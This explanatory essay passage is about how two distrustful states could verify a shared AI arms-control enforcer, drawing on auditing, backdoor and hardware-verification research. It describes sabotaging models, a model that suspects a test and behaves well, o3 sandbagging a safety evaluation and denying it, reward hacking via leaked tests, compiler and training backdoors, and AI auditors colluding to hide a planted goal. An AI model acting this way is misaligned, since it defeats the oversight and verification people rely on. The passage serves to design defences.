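In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier problem. They tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. Three of their five models would sabotage Anthropic's internal work, but the researchers hadn't trained them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

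The agent's own report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is only about 1.09. B should read the enforcer's most suspicious rulings rather than rely on an average.

Developers already use similar agents on models they release. One agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, uncovered some of the behaviours that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 system card, the safety report it published with the model. In a separate test, the same agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

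### When the model suspects a test

One of the saboteur models received an unauthorised request to deploy another AI model. Its written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal and raised the possibility that the request was a test. The model then refused, as a model without a hidden goal would have. An auditor who saw only the refusal, and not the reasoning, would have had no reason for concern.

Treutlein and colleagues didn't train saboteurs to recognise tests, and they acknowledge that a model that recognised them might behave well throughout an audit and sabotage real work later. Cywiński and colleagues cite a related case from 2025, in which OpenAI's o3, a widely used model, deliberately did badly in a fictional safety evaluation and denied it when asked.

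Reading a model's reasoning won't always help, either. Cywiński and colleagues also cite cases in which models exploited leaked test cases for programming problems without disclosing it. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to plan in writing, and the researchers expect that some future systems won't need to either. B would learn something important from reading that the enforcer intends to help A, but much less from finding no such statement.

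### The enforcer's ordinary work and its rare crises

The enforcer should be easier to audit than most of these models in one respect, because A and B have agreed on a short list of things it may do. Auditors of general models have to decide which odd behaviors are dangerous, and in the sandbagging game they often got this wrong. A and B can reject an enforcer that flatters generals or gives unrequested advice without working out why it does so. They might reject a sound enforcer this way, but they can train another.

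The cases that matter most are much harder to test. A might hide fifty missiles and prepare a surprise attack, or the enforcer might gain enough control over both sides' systems to take over. To stage such a crisis convincingly, A and B would need false satellite images, false messages from two armies and a consistent history of the months before. If the enforcer behaves well in 1,000 staged crises but only 20 are convincing, its clean record may count as only 20 tests. B could then be 95 percent confident only that the enforcer would misbehave in fewer than about 14 percent of real crises, rather than fewer than 0.3 percent.

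Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to stage the crisis. They fine-tune a copy of the model on obvious examples of the behaviour they suspect, but let training change only a small share of the numbers it would normally adjust. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this with

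R = (score for the behaviour after limited training) / (score after full training).

They tried it on Qwen3.6, an open model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. Ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this. When training could change 5 percent of the model's numbers, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, which a large search by other researchers had never found the model doing. The difference disappears if training can change all the numbers, and the model learns nothing if training can change too few.

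The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The auditor also still has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for.

B could test whether the enforcer is secretly loyal to A by training one copy on examples of favouring A and another on the same examples with the names swapped. If the first copy learned much faster, B would have a reason to refuse the deal, even without knowing what would trigger the loyalty. B could test for a hidden readiness to seize power in a similar way, using an unrelated behaviour for comparison. But training a copy on examples of seizing power might produce a program that would try to seize power even if the original would not, so A and B would have to keep that copy away from real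 weapons and destroy it afterwards.

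## How could two parties who distrust each other check the same enforcer?

B's audit covers only the copy of the enforcer that its auditors examined. A might install a different copy or tamper with the computers that run it. So before B gives the enforcer any power over its missiles, B needs evidence that the installed program is the one it agreed to and that A can't secretly change it later. A needs the same evidence about B. Neither wants the inspections to reveal secrets such as the locations of its silos.

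They could get much of this evidence by building the enforcer together:

1. They agree on the specification, the training data and the code.
2. They train the model while both sides watch.
3. They record a hash of the finished weights.
4. Each side audits the model separately.
5. They install the model and check it against the recorded hash.
6. They watch the hardware for as long as the deal lasts.

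Either side could cheat at every step. In the examples below A is the cheat, but B would have the same opportunities.

### Agreeing on the data and the code

A could slant the training disputes in its own favour. B could counter this by insisting on a copy of every dispute with the parties' names swapped. The data then can't favour A by name, but it can still favour A through facts that apply only to A. If only A has mobile launchers, for example, A could include many disputes in which the enforcer excuses a late report because a launcher was on the move. B also has to read the disputes with such differences in mind.

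Once they agree, each side computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the data and the code, so that A can't swap in another file later. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest using several kinds of hash at once when states need extreme certainty, since a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

### Tools that corrupt what they build

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a machine. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a corrupt compiler can add instructions that appear nowhere in the source code. Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described an attack that works like this:

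1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program, the rule makes the program accept a password that the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds another rule, which recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both rules into any new version of the compiler.
3. The attacker compiles all this and installs the result as the official compiler.
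4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code.

Programmers often build a compiler's next version with the existing one. After this attack, the new version is corrupt even if its source code is clean, because the installed compiler puts the rules back. If A supplied such a compiler, B could read every line of the enforcer's code and still end up with a program that ignores A's 101st missile. Thompson warned that the same trick would be even harder to detect at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a processor.

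Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed and tested a defence. Suppose A says that its compiler was the result of compiling the compiler's own source code. B can check this as follows:

1. B translates that source code with a different compiler, which B trusts. This gives B an intermediate compiler.
2. B uses the intermediate compiler to translate the same source code again.
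3. B compares the final result, bit by bit, with the compiler A supplied.

The intermediate compiler will probably contain different instructions from A's, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But if A's compiler has no hidden rules, both compilers do what the same source code specifies, so they should produce identical translations. If A's compiler does contain hidden rules, B's final result will lack them and will not match A's compiler.

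B's trusted compiler can be slow or have faults, as long as the faults don't affect this test. To defeat the test, A would have to corrupt B's compiler in exactly the same way, probably without knowing which one B will use. B could write one for the purpose. The method suits rivals because each can use its own compiler and neither has to trust the other's.

Wheeler tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. He found that the comparison can also fail for harmless reasons, such as a date stamp in a file, and B would have to track down each cause. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which B still has to read. B also has to repeat the test for every update. If A hid a rule in the source code in the second year and removed it in the third, the third year's compiler could still contain the rule even though its source code did not.

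### Training under observation

Double-compiling doesn't work for a model's weights, because two independent training methods won't produce the same numbers. B could repeat A's training exactly, but the weights might still differ slightly. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions matters. Standard arithmetic on most computers gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Over millions of steps, such differences can grow. A and B could avoid this by using identical machines and fixing the order of every operation. Otherwise B has to tolerate small differences, and A might hide a change among them.

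A could also plant a backdoor through the random numbers that training uses, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed. To prevent this, A and B can each choose a long secret number and publish its hash. Then they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and use the sum to generate all the random numbers for training. Neither can steer the sum, because each had to fix its number before seeing the other's. If A refuses to reveal its number after seeing B's, B should treat that as an attempt to cheat.

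If the training happens in A's data centre and B can't watch all of it, B can ask for a *proof of training data*, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023. A hands over the data, the training code and snapshots of the weights from throughout training. B reruns some of the stretches between snapshots to see whether they produce the weights A reported. B can also test whether each snapshot does unusually well on the examples used just before it was saved, because models tend to overfit briefly to recent data.

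Suppose training is divided into 1,000 stretches and B repeats 50. If A cheated in 60 of them, B has about a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one of those 60. If A cheated in only one, B's chance is 5 percent, and one stretch might be enough to plant a backdoor. Repeating all 1,000 would take as much computing as the original training. That seems practical if A and B are only fine-tuning a model on 10,000 disputes, but much less so for the general model they started from. A might also design its data or code to fool partial checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

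A *zero-knowledge proof of training* covers every training step without revealing the data. A commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then produces a mathematical proof that running the agreed training program on that dataset yields those weights. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a system that could do this for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images, and checking it took about 0.13 seconds.

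At that rate, a proof for 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, which A and B might accept for a small network that counts missiles in photographs. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for a language model with 10 billion would take about 285 years. Faster methods may have appeared since, but they would have to be about a thousand times faster to make a proof for the larger model practical. The proof also doesn't show that the data is harmless, and B can't read data that A keeps secret.

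### Separate audits and shared secrets

A and B should record the hash of the finished weights before either side reveals its tests. Otherwise A could train the model to pass B's tests. B can also publish a hash of its tests in advance, so A can later check that B didn't invent a new test as an excuse to reject the enforcer.

To audit the enforcer well, both sides need access to its weights, but one side could use a private copy to search for photographs that fool it. They could keep the weights in a jointly guarded data centre and encrypt them with one key from each side, so that neither can open them alone. Harack and colleagues describe a similar double lock.

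*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that both sides must know they are testing the right model, and that the tests must be secure for both. *Confidential computing* could help. Chips with this feature are meant to hide code and data even from the machine's operators, and they can issue a signed statement of which program they are running. B could then test the enforcer without showing A the tests, and A could provide secret missile data without showing it to B.

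Some leading AI chips already have the feature. But Harack and colleagues note that the version on Nvidia's Hopper chips isn't intended to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a great power could attempt one. A and B would therefore have to guard the chips they rely on.

The enforcer's answers can reveal data that is itself kept hidden. Suppose B may ask whether A has a silo in any area B chooses. By halving the area each time, B can find the silo on a grid of a million squares with twenty yes-or-no answers. Harack and colleagues raise a similar concern about checks on a country's power grid. So A and B must agree on which questions each side may ask and how often.

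### Installing the right copy

When installing the enforcer, A could put a different model on the machine. If B queries the machine for its program's hash, a rigged machine can return the correct hash while running something else. Wheeler describes this attack on compilers and suggests shutting the system down and reading its storage directly. B could do that with its own equipment, but a rigged processor could still alter the program while it runs.

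B therefore has to check the chips too. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to examine every part of a finished advanced chip, with its tens of billions of transistors, without destroying it. B could have some of the machines taken apart and let the enforcer use the rest. Suppose A supplies N machines and has altered k of them, and B opens n at random. The chance that B finds at least one altered machine is

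1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n machines from N. If A has altered one machine out of 20 and B opens 10, B finds it half the time. If A has altered three, B finds at least one about 89 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered machine, B would have to open 19 and leave the enforcer with one.

A better design would limit the harm that one altered machine can do. Suppose B opens nine machines, and the enforcer acts only when a majority of the other eleven agree. A then needs at least six altered machines among those eleven to control the vote. If A alters exactly six, the chance that B opens none of them is about 1.2 percent. But if a single altered machine can send B's secrets to A, voting won't prevent the leak or undo it.

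The formula also assumes that B recognises an altered chip when it opens one. B needs the exact design to do that, but manufacturers keep it secret. Wheeler notes that they sometimes change a chip's layout in ways that even its designers aren't allowed to see.

A and B could avoid some of these problems by making the chips together or by using older, simpler chips, which inspectors can examine much more reliably. The older chips would be slower, but speed hardly matters for the small program that compares two missile counts with the limit. A large language model would still need advanced chips.

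### Watching the machines for thirty years

After installation, A could secretly open a machine and replace a part. Some precautions against this are cheap. Harack and colleagues mention identifying chips with glitter glue and photographs, because each smear of glitter has its own pattern. B could seal the cases the same way. The parties could also install cameras, and have the chips answer coded messages every few seconds so that nobody can remove a chip unnoticed.

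But chips also fail without tampering. If the enforcer uses 1,000 chips and each lasts ten years on average, about two will fail every week. A could disguise tampering as a repair, so B should inspect replacement parts as carefully as the originals.

Sensors can also leak information. Measurements of a chip's power use, taken a thousand times a second, can reveal the data it is processing. Averages over longer periods are much safer, and Harack and colleagues think they could still help B notice unauthorised work.

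Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks on large AI projects: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each is meant to provide largely independent evidence, so a party that cheats would have to evade all six. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but states could probably evade the technical ones until researchers solve several problems. Scher and Thiergart add that more physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often make up for missing technology.

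The six layers are designed for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Altering an enforcer could take far less computing power. Betley's team changed GPT-4o's behaviour with about 6,000 examples. A and B would therefore need to account for every computation on the enforcer's machines and every update to its weights, not just look for large projects.

### Britain and Norway's instrument

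Britain and Norway worked on a similar problem when they studied how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead. Hoibraten (2011) describes this as the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The inspectors need to know that the host is dismantling a real warhead, but they mustn't learn how to make one. According to a joint paper published by the UK government (2010), both sides are responsible for preventing this. The host must control access, and the inspectors must avoid acquiring sensitive information.

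Norway and Britain practised by playing invented states. In 2008 and 2009, Norway played Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, which didn't. In 2010 they swapped roles.

They also designed an *information barrier* together. A detector measures radiation from an object in a closed container, and electronics process the signal and release only a result that isn't secret. According to the UK government, such a system can succeed only if both parties fully trust it. The team used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of weapon material so both sides could openly discuss every part of the design.

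They still had to decide who would provide the equipment. The host in the 2010 exercise wanted to supply and operate it for security reasons. A UK government presentation (2012) records that the host could do so, but had to accept random selection and confirmatory inspection. A and B could do the same. If A supplied twenty supposedly identical machines, B could choose at random which to open and which to use, so A couldn't reserve the untampered machines for inspection.

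Work on the barrier continued from 2010 to 2015, according to *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015). The project also ran six exercises with students from universities in six countries to study what gives people confidence in an inspection. Two friendly countries spent years on an instrument with a very narrow job, and a trained enforcer would be much harder to check. But A and B could copy the countries' method of practising on something harmless. They might first build an enforcer for fishing quotas, and each side would try to rig it while the other tried to catch the attempt.

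### When one side is the better auditor

Suppose A's audits catch 90 percent of rigged enforcers and B's catch 30 percent. Each side starts 90 percent confident that the other hasn't rigged the enforcer, and both audits find nothing. A's confidence rises to about 99 percent, but B's rises only to about 93 percent. If each needs 98 percent before it will sign, A signs and B refuses, even if the enforcer is sound.

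A therefore has a reason to share its auditing tools. B can't simply trust them, because A might leave out the tool that would find A's own backdoor. B could tamper with some models itself and check whether the tools detect it. This would show how well the tools detect B's tampering, but A's might be harder to detect.

The weaker auditor, B, could also do more of the building. If B runs the training and buys the chips, A has fewer chances to cheat and B has less to check. A can then use its greater auditing skill to check B's work. B would need the expertise to build the enforcer, though, which it may lack if it is also poor at auditing.

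Unequal skill at finding flaws is a problem even if nobody cheats. Suppose training has accidentally left ten flaws that favour A and ten that favour B. A finds nine of each kind but reports only the nine that favour B. B finds three of each kind and reports only the three that favour A. After the parties fix the reported flaws, seven that favour A remain and one that favours B.

A and B could reduce this bias by training the enforcer to know them only as Party 1 and Party 2, then assigning those labels by coin toss after the audits. If A found a flaw that favoured Party 1, A wouldn't know whether the flaw would help or hurt it, so it would have more reason to report the flaw. The coin toss wouldn't help with flaws that depend on real differences between the parties, such as A's mobile launchers.

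### When AI systems build the enforcer

A and B might leave most of the building and auditing to their own AI systems. If those systems collude, as they do in the stories about Consensus-1, separate audits lose their value. Suppose each side's AI auditor misses a hidden goal 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1 percent of the time. But if the two systems planted the goal together, both will report finding nothing, however good they are at auditing.

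People could test the auditors by secretly planting faults in the enforcer. An AI auditor that wanted to conceal a goal hidden in the enforcer, and couldn't tell it from the planted faults, would have to report both or neither. But an auditor that had helped to plant the goal would probably recognise it, and could pass the test by reporting everything else.

People could also use tools that the AI systems could not have corrupted. For double-compiling, Wheeler suggests trying a much older operating system and a different type of processor to make the test more independent. With such tools and a simple chip, people might establish that the machine runs exactly the file whose hash they recorded. They would still need help to find out what goal the weights in that file give the enforcer.

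### When a third party does the checking

A third party could examine both sides' secrets and report only whether the enforcer had passed. A and B would have to trust it to report honestly and keep the secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system might one day do this. A and B could erase the AI after the inspection, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory, but before using it they would have to check it in much the same way as the enforcer.

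The parties don't have to trust a third party as much when others can repeat its work. Wheeler proposes that independent organisations perform double-compiling and publish the hashes of the source code and the finished program. Anyone with the source code can then repeat the process and compare the hashes. Nobody can dismantle the same chip twice, so B should have its own people there to watch.

A and B could also appoint one inspector each and sign only if both approve the enforcer. B is then protected as long as its own inspector is honest and competent, whatever A does to A's inspector. A's inspector could reject a sound enforcer, but A could already block the deal by refusing to sign. Requiring both inspectors' approval after signing would be riskier, because either side could then stop the enforcer on its own.
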